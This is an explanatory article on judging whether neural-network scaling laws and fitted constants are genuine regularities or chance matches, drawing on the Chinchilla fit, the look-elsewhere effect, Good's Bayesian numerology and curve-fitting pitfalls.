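# Telling genuine regularities in neural networks from numerical coincidences and overfitted curves

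## What counts as a law or a constant of a neural network

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a neural network's error as a function of its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Researchers also report simple constants, such as a best ratio of about twenty tokens (short pieces of training text) to each parameter (adjustable number) in a language model. Engineers use both to plan large, expensive training runs. Some of these regularities have held up in new networks and under new ways of measuring, and others have not, but both kinds can look equally good on a graph of the original data. Here, a regularity counts as genuine if it holds in new data and under stated changes of conditions, and if neither the researcher's search nor the measuring method produced it.

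### Training, loss and size

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop that starts with random parameter values. The network makes a prediction about a sample of data, a loss function measures the prediction's error, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, researchers test the network on data they kept out of training, because a network can also do well on its training data by memorising it.

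A language model's data is text, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long stretch of text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

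Most scaling laws relate this loss to N, the number of parameters, D, the number of training tokens, or C, the compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers have to choose which parameters to count in N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. The loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on N when these tables were counted, but without them, networks of different depths followed a single trend, apart from very shallow or oddly proportioned ones.

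Compute, C, follows from N and D. To process one token, a network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N operations per token, and C is about 6ND for the whole run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six networks of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The 6 is therefore a constant with a known origin, accurate to within about ten percent for ordinary networks of this design.

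### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^k, where the number k is the exponent. Suppose that a network with 1 million parameters has an error of 0.8, one with 10 million has 0.4 and one with 100 million has 0.2. On ordinary axes these points drop steeply and then trail off. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, they lie on a straight line, since every tenfold increase in size halves the error. The slope of the line is the logarithm of one half to base ten, about −0.30, and this slope is the exponent. (In most papers on scaling the minus sign goes into the formula and the exponent appears as a positive number.)

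The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data was plentiful, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

No such line can continue forever, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model's loss can fall below a floor called the irreducible loss, usually written E. Only the excess over this floor follows a power law. If the floor in the example above is 1.7, the recorded losses are 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9, which form a curve on logarithmic axes and become a straight line once 1.7 is subtracted from each. Researchers don't know the floor beforehand, so they estimate it from the same runs as the exponent, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation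 to Emergence* that an error in one estimate can distort the other. A single exponent describes only the middle of the three ranges that Zhao and Ren (2026) identify in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. As data grows, the loss starts on a plateau where the network does little better than guess, then falls with a steady slope, then levels off at the floor.

### The standard formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and summed up their final losses in one equation that has since become the usual starting point:

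L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, and E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of the text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because even the best network of that size falls short of an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

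For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about the same compute budget but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.032, but its additional data lowers it by 0.088. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher across a wide range of tests. The split of a fixed compute budget between N and D that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

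Some parts of this equation are better grounded than others. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the division into three terms from a general argument about prediction error, but they assumed the power-law shape of the second and third terms before fitting. Theory for simpler cases had suggested exponents of one half, and the runs gave lower values. The gap between their 0.34 and the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues does not show a fourfold disagreement, because 0.076 describes the whole loss and 0.34 describes only a part of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues say that the constants fixing the position of their curve depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The same must be true of the 1.69, which is a loss per token for one collection of text and one way of splitting it.

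All these numbers are specific to the recipe used to obtain them, meaning the full set of training choices (architecture, data, learning algorithm, schedule). The word "law" can suggest that they hold more widely. Zhao treats scaling laws as regularities of a controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the recipe and the evaluation stay comparable from run to run.

### Four strengths of claim

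The claim that neural networks obey a law can mean any of four things, and evidence for a weaker claim is only weak support for a stronger one.

The weakest is description, which means that the formula matches the runs at hand. The equation of Hoffmann and colleagues matches their own runs well, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirmed by refitting it to a large set of them. A good match is not very surprising, because the fitting procedure chooses five numbers to produce one.

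To be predictive as well as descriptive, a formula fitted to small runs must give the loss of larger runs of the same recipe. The open project Marin registered a forecast in advance that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 300 times the compute used for the forecast, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of its models. But a formula can describe small runs well and still predict larger ones poorly. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* fitted the Hoffmann equation to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones, the equation's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

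A law may also hold across recipes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents for both model size and data are fixed at one third while the coefficients vary, and they report good fits to language models from separately designed families. They offer this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Their main fits set the exponents to one third in advance, so they show that this value is compatible with the data more than that it fits better than other values. Other work suggests caution about applying whole formulas across recipes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that the dependence on size differs between model families, although a law from one family plus a single trained model from a second is sometimes enough to estimate the second family's performance. *InfoLaw* (2026) notes that an ordinary scaling law needs new experiments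 and a new fit when the mixture of training data changes.

The strongest claim is that a known mechanism produces the number. For example, when a network trains by plain gradient descent on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature of its loss surface tends to rise to 2/η and stay near it, where η is the learning rate, or step size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. On a simple bowl-shaped surface with curvature above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In real networks, the resulting oscillations push the parameters back towards flatter regions.

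There is no agreed explanation for the exponents of scaling laws. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet robustly predict them from the data and the architecture. Liu and Gore think they have identified the mechanisms, including how a network converts its raw scores into probabilities. But straight lines on logarithmic axes arise easily. Zhao and Ren derive one from a network that divides the space of inputs into ever finer cells, and another from rare features of the data that appear only after long sampling. A reader cannot tell from a fitted line alone which of these mechanisms is at work, if either is.

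### How a pattern can mislead

Someone who tries enough formulas on enough measured quantities will eventually find a striking match by chance. Statisticians call this source of false regularities the look-elsewhere effect.

A pattern can also be an artefact of the method or the metric. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss a well-known case in which the arithmetic ability of GPT models seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. The jump went away when researchers scored answers by how many tokens separated them from the correct one, instead of by accuracy.

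People also mistake sound local descriptions for general laws. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of twenty training tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) implies that this ratio stays constant as budgets grow only if the scaling exponents α and β are equal. Developers who want a model that takes little compute to run deliberately use far more tokens per parameter.

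Numerology is the practice of matching measured numbers to simple formulas without a theory that predicts them. The statistician I. J. Good used the word in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology* with no occult sense and, he wrote, no disparagement. He considered a formula numerological to anyone who thinks nobody has explained it, and correct if a good explanation exists, even an undiscovered one. He also allowed that a formula can be partly right. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. In a table of 49 atomic weights from 1960, Good counted 27 within 0.1 of a whole number, when about 10 would be expected by chance. Prout's rule is false as stated, but the excess needed an explanation, which physicists later found in the make-up of the atomic nucleus.

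The appearance of a numerical match is a poor guide to whether it is a law or a coincidence. Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, compare two cases from physics. In 1951 Friedrich Lenz noted that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, then measured as 1836.12, equals 6π^5 to the same number of digits. No accepted theory yields that expression, and the modern value of 1836.1527 differs from it by far more than the measurement error. The second case is the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the power that a perfectly black body radiates at a given temperature. How Boltzmann's constant, Planck's constant and the speed of light enter the formula can be worked out from the units, but the pure number in front, 40.8026, cannot. That number agrees with 2π^5/15 to seven figures. This expression looks as odd as 6π^5, but it can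 be derived exactly from Planck's theory of radiation, which gives the number as 2π times the integral of x³/(e^x − 1) from zero to infinity. The integral is exactly π^4/15.

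## How surprising is a match with a simple number

Lenz's 6π^5 would be a surprising match to a five-digit number if it were the first formula he tried, but he did not report how many formulas he had tried or how many other measured numbers he had looked at. The relevant chance is therefore that some formula would match some number, which can be far larger than the chance of the one published match. Physicists who search for new particles face the same problem and have developed statistics for it.

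### Many chances to find a match

The look-elsewhere effect means that a striking result is more likely to arise by chance when it could have appeared in many places. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish two probabilities, both calculated on the assumption that there is no real signal. The local p-value is the chance of a signal at least as strong as the observed one in the place where it appeared. The global p-value is the chance of a signal that strong anywhere in the search. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

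For independent chances the calculation is short. Suppose that each comparison has a probability p of matching by luck. A single comparison then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent comparisons all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance of at least one match is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a researcher measures 50 unrelated quantities in a network and compares each with a simple constant, using a tolerance that an arbitrary number would meet 1% of the time. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so the trials factor is about 39. With 200 quantities, the chance is 87%. If the researcher reported only the best match, it would appear to have had a 1% chance of occurring.

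Trials factors of this size are normal in physics. When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson, its signal was 5.9 standard deviations above the background, a local probability of 1.7 in a billion. The global probability, which accounts for the wide range of masses ATLAS had searched, was about a hundred times larger, at 1.7 in ten million. The signal was still easily significant after this correction. In a 1968 survey recounted by Grosso and colleagues, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year in their histograms. Chance would then produce several bumps of four standard deviations and hundreds of three every year, enough to account for the many claimed particles that nobody could confirm. A program from the same period, called GAME, hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve.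 The first physicist to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

The size of the factor depends on what counts as elsewhere. A student may count only the range of masses in one analysis, while the head of a laboratory could count every analysis done there and so find the same bump less remarkable. Grosso and colleagues don't think there is one right answer, but they want every global p-value to come with a statement of the search it covers. The proponents of a new particle with a mass near 151 GeV corrected their result by a factor of 5, but *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) put the factor at about 12. Neither figure covers the choices of test and dataset that the proponents may have made after seeing the data, because nobody outside the group knew what those choices were.

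### Searches that overlap

The formula above fails when the chances are not independent. In a search for a particle of unknown mass, bumps at 125 and 126 units draw on mostly the same events, so a chance excess at one usually appears at the other too. Treating every position as a separate trial would make the correction too severe, and testing positions closer together could make it arbitrarily severe.

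A safe alternative is to simulate the whole search many times on data that contain no particle, and count how often the largest bump is at least as large as the one in the real data. Reaching the probabilities that physicists require for a discovery would take about ten million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a method that needs far fewer. At each assumed mass, the physicist computes how much better the data fit with a bump there than without one, and plots this quantity against mass. Each time the curve rises through a chosen level, there is in effect one separate chance of a false signal. The curve rarely crosses a high level, but a known formula gives the rate at which crossings become rarer as the level goes up. The physicist can therefore count the crossings of a low level in a small number of simulations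 and extrapolate to a high one.

In their example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings, which corresponds to 5.58 independent regions. The trials factor is then roughly 1 + 1.25 × 5.58 × Z, where Z is the height of the bump in standard deviations. This gives about 22 for a bump of three standard deviations and 36 for one of five. The trials factor is larger than the number of regions because the search also shifts the bump to the best position within each region. About a million simulations agreed closely with the predicted probabilities for large bumps.

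Formulas overlap too. Several expressions can give almost the same number, and a measurement with a wide margin of error will match all of them. No one has a crossing formula for arithmetic expressions, but the safe alternative still works, which is to replace the measured number with others and have a computer run the same search on each.

### Counting the formulas

Amir and colleagues did this for expressions about as complex as 6π^5. They allowed fourteen constants (the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant 0.5772, the golden ratio 1.618 and its reciprocal) and seven operations (adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing, powers, roots and logarithms). Each expression applies one operation to two constants, then a second operation to the result and a third constant. That gives 14³ × 7², or about 134,000 expressions, many of which have equal values.

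They then calculated what share of the numbers with one decimal place some expression matches to every digit. The expressions covered every number with one or two digits, about 86% of those with three (10.0 to 99.9), and 1.2% of those with five, such as 1836.1. Amir and colleagues conclude that Lenz's match is mildly surprising, but that a match with a three- or four-digit number would not be. When they allowed a longer list of named mathematical constants, coverage of five-digit numbers rose to 42%. How surprising a match is therefore depends heavily on how many constants the searcher was willing to use.

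The 1.2% also assumes that Lenz was interested in this one ratio from the start. Vanchurin, in *Numerical search for a fundamental theory*, cites a list of 26 fundamental constants of physics. If each of them had a 1.2% chance of matching, the chance of a match somewhere would be 1 − 0.988^26, or 27%. (The real chances differ from one constant to another, according to its size and how well it is known.)

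The gap between 6π^5 and the modern value of the proton-to-electron mass ratio is 0.035. Lenz's 1951 figure was uncertain by 0.05, so the gap was too small to detect then. In NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants*, a table of recommended values from the US standards institute, the uncertainty is now 0.000000032, about a million times smaller than the gap.

Another way to judge a match is to check whether the measured value has a simpler formula than nearby numbers. Vanchurin tried this on the Weinberg angle, a constant of particle physics that he took as 0.48290 ± 0.00005. The expression 2/(1 + π) falls inside that interval. He searched 300 intervals of the same width around it, using only 1, π, e and the four operations of arithmetic, and found that 1.7% of them had an expression as simple. When he also allowed square roots, the share rose to 4.7%. For a second constant, allowing square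 roots made √π/e available, which turned an ordinary result into one that only 2% of the neighbouring intervals matched. Neither list of operations is the correct one, and Vanchurin wrote that only better measurements could decide.

### Good's method

Formula counting treats all expressions alike, although a physicist would take some more seriously than others. Good used Bayes' theorem to make these judgements explicit. In the form he used, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false.

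His main example was a formula of his own. The neutron is slightly heavier than the proton, and Good proposed that the difference, as a fraction of the proton's mass, is

(136/720) × artanh(f)

Here f is the fine-structure constant, a pure number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Applying artanh, a function borrowed from the theory of relativity, raises f by about 18 parts in a million.

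Good multiplied several guesses to estimate the formula's prior probability, meaning its probability before any comparison with data. The number 136 was central to a theory by the physicist Arthur Eddington whose testable predictions had failed, and Good put the chance that it was physically fundamental between 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. He put the chance that the denominator is a whole number for some unknown reason between 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, and the chance that this whole number is 720 between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5. He then divided by 3 to account for special selection, because he could equally well have divided by the neutron's mass or by the average of the two. The result is between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 600. For the version with artanh, he divided both ends by 3 again, which gives between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800.

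To calculate the Bayes factor, Good divided the measured mass difference by the predicted one and got 0.9999981, with an uncertainty of 0.0000044. An exact formula would give a true ratio of 1, so we would expect a measurement within a few millionths of 1. Good assumed that the ratio could have been almost anything if the formula was false. On that assumption, the observed value was 83,000 times more probable if the formula was true than if it was false, and the final odds in its favour were between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1.

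Good found further support in other pairs of particles, whose mass differences seemed to be whole-number multiples of the same unit. With seven pairs, the combined Bayes factor was 17.5 million. For an eighth pair, the multiple was 0.26 ± 0.15 instead of a whole number, and Good restricted the hypothesis to particles without the heavy bottom quark that this pair contains. He had a physical argument for the restriction, but he made it after seeing the misfit and applied no penalty for it, although he had applied one for the choice of denominator.

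Good's formula also predicted digits that nobody had yet measured. With the current fine-structure constant, it gives a neutron–proton mass ratio of 1.00137841329. NIST gives 1.00137841946, with an uncertainty of 0.00000000040. The difference is about 15 times the uncertainty, so the formula is not exact. Good could not have known this, because the uncertainty in his day was about 15 times larger and the measured value agreed with his formula. The formula still gives the mass difference to within one part in 220,000. Good had left open the weaker hypothesis that the formula is a very good approximation for some unknown reason. The new measurement does not rule this out, but the weaker hypothesis does not predict the next digit, so measurements can hardly count against it.

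Lenz's formula fared similarly under this method. Good gave each of seven proposals for the proton–electron ratio a complexity, based on how often their numbers and operations occur in physics articles and on his own ranking of them. Complexity is on the same scale as the number of correct digits, so the difference between the two is a rough guide to the odds. For 6π^5 he had 4.7 correct digits against a complexity of 3.8, a surplus of 0.9, or odds of about 8 to 1 in its favour. None of the other formulas he scored had a surplus. He judged that Lenz's formula had been better than an even bet when Lenz proposed it, although he knew by then that it was not exact. Both formulas that his method favoured have therefore failed as exact statements, which suggests that his starting probabilities were too high. The method does at least make those probabilities explicit, so readers can substitute their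 own. If the starting probability for the neutron–proton formula is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,800, the odds become 12 to 1 against.

### Bode's law and the choice of a chance model

The Bayes factor also depends on what data we would expect if the formula were false. The statisticians Good and Bradley Efron disagreed about this for Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule puts Mercury at 0.4 and later positions at 0.4 plus 0.3 times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It gives 0.7 for Venus (the true distance is 0.72), 1.0 for the Earth (1.00), 1.6 for Mars (1.52), 5.2 for Jupiter (5.20) and 10.0 for Saturn (9.5). It also gives a position at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, where there is no planet.

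Astronomers knew the rule before they found Uranus in 1781 and the asteroid Ceres in 1801. Uranus is at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6, and Ceres is at 2.77. Neptune, found in 1846, is at 30.1, but the rule gives 38.8.

In 1969 Good argued in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* that Bode's law was more than a coincidence. Efron replied there in 1971, in *Does an observed sequence of numbers follow a simple rule?*, and reached the opposite conclusion from the same planets. He objected to Good's chance model, which did not require the gaps between neighbouring planets to widen with distance from the Sun. The actual gaps do widen, so any rule that doubles at each step will do well against such a model. When Efron used a chance model with widening gaps, most of the rule's advantage disappeared. Good did not give up the law entirely, and in his later chapter he placed it with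 Prout's rule among hypotheses that are probably wrong but may point to something better.

Both men did the arithmetic correctly, but they were answering different questions. Efron's seems more useful, since everyone could already see that the gaps widen. The same choice comes up with neural networks. Loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly under almost any account of learning, so showing that a formula beats random scatter is only weak evidence for it.

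### A fitted exponent of 0.34

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for model size. If its standard error is 0.03, a figure that depends on the fitting method, then 1/3, 1/π, 1/e and (ln 2)/2 are all within one standard error of the estimate. Another simple expression, e/8, is closer than any of them, at 0.3398.

If an exponent were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would come within 0.03 of a given constant in this region 6% of the time. It would come within 0.03 of at least one of the four constants 11% of the time, because the constants are so close together that their margins overlap and together cover 0.288 to 0.398. Treating the four matches as independent would give 1 − 0.94^4, or 22%, which is too high.

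Even 11% is too low, because these four constants were chosen only for being near 0.34. If the exponent had been 0.51, someone would have mentioned 1/2, and if it had been 0.62, the golden ratio. Each constant covers an interval of width 0.06, so seventeen well-placed constants would cover everything from 0 to 1 and guarantee a match. The expressions that Amir and colleagues generated cluster around 1, so a searcher could easily find seventeen.

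Now suppose a larger experiment gives 0.334 ± 0.003. The table compares the two results using Good's method. In each case, the rival hypothesis is that the exponent could have been anything from 0 to 1.

| Constant | Value | Bayes factor at 0.34 ± 0.03 | Bayes factor at 0.334 ± 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3333 | 13 | 130 |
| (ln 2)/2 | 0.3466 | 13 | 0.02 |
| 1/π | 0.3183 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| 1/e | 0.3679 | 9 | below 10^−25 |

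The wide measurement raises the odds of every candidate by about the same amount, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. The narrow one raises the odds of 1/3 and nearly rules out the others. A tenfold gain in precision therefore makes a match ten times as impressive and also nearly rules out competing candidates.

The square of Euler's constant is 0.3332, and no scaling experiment is likely to distinguish that from 1/3. The two values differ in how probable they were before the experiment. Suppose someone noticed the match with 1/3 only after seeing the result, and the starting odds that such a match is genuine are 1 to 1,000. A Bayes factor of 130 raises them to about 1 to 8, so the match is still probably a coincidence. If a theory had predicted 1/3 before the experiment, and seemed plausible enough for starting odds of 1 to 4, the same data would raise them to about 32 to 1 in favour.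 A formula fixed in advance also needs no trials factor, because only one value is tested. Liu and Gore's proposal of 1/3 could be tested this way, but only on exponents measured after they made it, using fits that don't assume 1/3.

The result depends on the rival hypothesis, as it did for the planets. If a sceptic said that exponents of this kind are nearly always between 0.2 and 0.5, whatever the reason, every Bayes factor in the table would be smaller by a factor of 3.3.

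Grosso and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for searches that use machine learning. A flexible model fitted to a whole dataset can fit a chance fluctuation anywhere in it, so the fitting amounts to a huge search that nobody has written down. They would use such a model only to suggest where a signal may be, then test whether the signal is real in a second analysis, with the signal specified beforehand and with independent data. A researcher who notices that an exponent is close to 1/3 can likewise treat the match as a suggestion and train new networks to test it.

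### The golden ratio and the training of networks

The golden ratio, about 0.618, is the positive solution of p = (1 − p)/p. (Its reciprocal, about 1.618, goes by the same name.) *The Golden Ratio of Learning and Momentum* (Jaeger, 2020) argues that this ratio determines two settings that engineers normally find by trial and error. These are the learning rate, or step size, and the momentum weight, which is the share of the previous step that the algorithm adds to the current one.

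The derivation begins with a model of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, in which p is the concentration of calcium ions outside the terminal of the sending cell and (1 − p)/p is the signal the cell perceives. Jaeger regards p as the actual signal, and the two agree when p is 0.618. In a second part of the model, the equilibrium signal is 1/√2, or 0.707. To reconcile the two values, he multiplies 1/√2 by the momentum weight and requires the product to be 0.618, which makes the momentum weight 0.874. He then sets the learning rate to (1 − 0.874)², or 0.016. He writes that both values closely match those in common use, around 0.9 for momentum and typically 0.01 for the learning rate.

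Jaeger's values are a weak match to the customary momentum of 0.9 and learning rate of 0.01, and those targets are themselves vague. They are round numbers that people found to work, and Jaeger notes that reported learning rates range over several orders of magnitude. A theory that gave a learning rate of 0.005 or 0.03 could have been presented as an equal success. For momentum, √π/2 is 0.886 and e/3 is 0.906, and both are closer to 0.9 than Jaeger's value is. He also knew the customary values before he derived his own, and a different choice at several steps of the derivation, such as the squaring at the end, would have given a different number.

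A more basic problem with any universal learning rate is that the best value depends on the units of the loss. If an engineer multiplies the loss by ten, all its slopes become ten times as steep, and she has to divide the learning rate by ten to get the same steps as before. Amir and colleagues make the same complaint about the observation that a year has roughly π × 10^7 seconds, because the match depends on the human choice of the second. Jaeger specifies his own loss function, and 0.016 might be a good value for it, but then the learning rates that other people use with other loss functions are no evidence for that value.

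Jaeger tested the proposal on 10,000 small images of handwritten digits. With a standard squared-error loss, a small network classified 77.4% of them correctly without momentum and 98.9% with it. With the new loss and momentum, it reached 99.4%. Momentum helped a great deal on this task, and the derived settings work, but the experiment can't show that they work better than neighbouring values such as 0.85 or 0.95, because Jaeger did not report results for those. If those values did equally well, the results would give no reason to prefer settings derived from the golden ratio.

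Later papers reach the golden ratio from other starting points. *A Dual Process Model for Optimizing Cross Entropy in Neural Networks* (2021) derives both settings from an equilibrium between two processes. *Double-Bayesian Learning* (Jaeger, 2024) starts from Bayes' theorem and again arrives at settings similar to the customary ones. These derivations are not independent, so their agreement deserves less attention than it otherwise would. The 2024 paper brings in assumptions that lead back to p = (1 − p)/p. One is that the probability of A given B and the probability of B given A add up to one, which is not a rule of probability. For example, rain nearly always comes with clouds, and clouds come with rain perhaps a third of the time, so the two probabilities add up to well over one.

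## Curves fitted to a single set of training runs

An exponent such as 0.34 ± 0.03 and its margin of error both come from a curve fit. The training runs often determine the exponent less precisely than the published figures suggest, which matters when judging whether it equals 1/3. When other researchers repeated the best-known fit, using the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, they got a higher loss floor, a steeper exponent for data and a far wider margin of error.

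### From training runs to five numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of each size for four lengths of time, and also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Most studies are smaller. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Among those that reported how many points they fitted each law to, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four.

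The choice of runs can determine the result. Li and colleagues fitted the standard equation to subsets of several collections of runs. The fit put the best ratio for large budgets below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs at or below that ratio, and above 22 when they kept only runs at 22 or more. A study can therefore support the rule of twenty only if its runs extend well to both sides of twenty.

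Each run also needs good settings, such as the learning rate, because a badly tuned network has a higher loss than its size and data require. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. It fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings tried at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit. A clear but imprecise law appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore probably raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which would make the curve look steeper than it is.

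The researcher then records a loss for each run, usually the one at the end of training. Some researchers also include losses from partway through, to get more points from the same runs. Li and colleagues found that this only sometimes made the fit more stable.

Next comes a fitting loss, which measures how far a candidate curve lies from the recorded points. (It is separate from the network's own loss.) The usual choice starts from the residual z, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the recorded one, so that z = 0.01 means a prediction about 1% too high. The Huber function turns each residual into a penalty:

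z²/2 if |z| is at most δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if it is larger

Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001. With a squared penalty, a run that missed the curve by 10% would count a hundred times as much as one that missed by 1%. With the Huber function it counts about ten times as much, so a few failed runs can't pull the whole curve towards them. But the function also reduces the influence of informative runs that lie far from the curve. In the Chinchilla fit, it treated many of the low-compute runs as outliers and gave more weight to the large ones.

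The fitted constants depend on how the fit penalizes errors. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the same equation to 217 of the Chinchilla runs in several ways. Squared errors gave a loss floor of 1.91 and a data exponent of 0.46, while a Huber penalty gave 1.83 and 0.41.

Finally, an optimizer searches for the parameters with the lowest total penalty, starting from a guess and adjusting it until further steps barely lower the penalty. The penalty has several local minima, so the result can depend on the starting point. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The grid had five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B.

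Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate the margin of error for a curve's fitted parameters. They draw a new sample from the existing runs many times, allowing repeats, and fit the curve to each sample. The spread of the fitted parameters indicates how much the result depends on which runs happened to be in the study.

### Two routes to the best model size

Most users of a scaling law want to know how large a model to train on a given budget. One way to find out is to fit all five parameters directly and work out the best size from them. On a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves fewer training tokens, since D = C/(6N). At the best size, the gain from slightly more parameters exactly cancels the harm from slightly fewer tokens, which happens when

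αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α = β, then a = 0.5, so model size and data grow at the same rate.

The other common method starts with a fixed compute budget. The researcher trains models of different sizes with that budget and plots their final losses against the logarithm of N. The points form a U shape, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to them is near the best size for that budget. The researcher repeats this for several budgets and plots the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line through these points is the exponent a. Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have all used this method. It needs only simple fits instead of the five-parameter one, but it doesn't estimate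 the floor E, so it cannot predict a loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. They got 0.50 from the lowest loss reached at each level of compute during training, 0.49 from the parabolas, and 0.46 from the direct fit. They regarded the results as comparable. For a compute budget a thousand times larger, 0.49 implies a model about 30 times larger, and 0.46 implies one about 24 times larger.

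### The trade-off between floor and exponent

In a direct fit, an error in the exponents can mask an error in the floor. Suppose the true law is L = 2 + x^(−0.3), where x is size, data or compute. At x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the losses are 3.000, 2.501, 2.251 and 2.126. Subtracting the true floor of 2 leaves 1.000, 0.501, 0.251 and 0.126, which lie on a straight line with slope −0.30 on logarithmic axes.

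A researcher who assumes a floor of 1.9 gets 1.100, 0.601, 0.351 and 0.226 instead. The extra 0.1 raises the first number by 10% and the last by 79%, so the best straight line through the logarithms is flatter, with a slope of −0.23. The table shows the same calculation for other floors.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the four points | Predicted loss at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
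| 1.80 | 0.19 | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| 1.90 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 1.94 |
| 2.00 (true) | 0.30 | none | 2.02 |
| 2.05 | 0.36 | 1.7% | 2.06 |

All four curves stay within 2% of the data. The curve with a floor of 1.9 passes slightly below the first and last points and slightly above the middle two, by 0.009 to 0.042. Zhao advises researchers to inspect the residuals as well as the exponent because of patterns like this. With only four runs, though, random variation could easily hide the pattern. Czech and colleagues used standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 in a simulation matched to the scatter in real scaling experiments.

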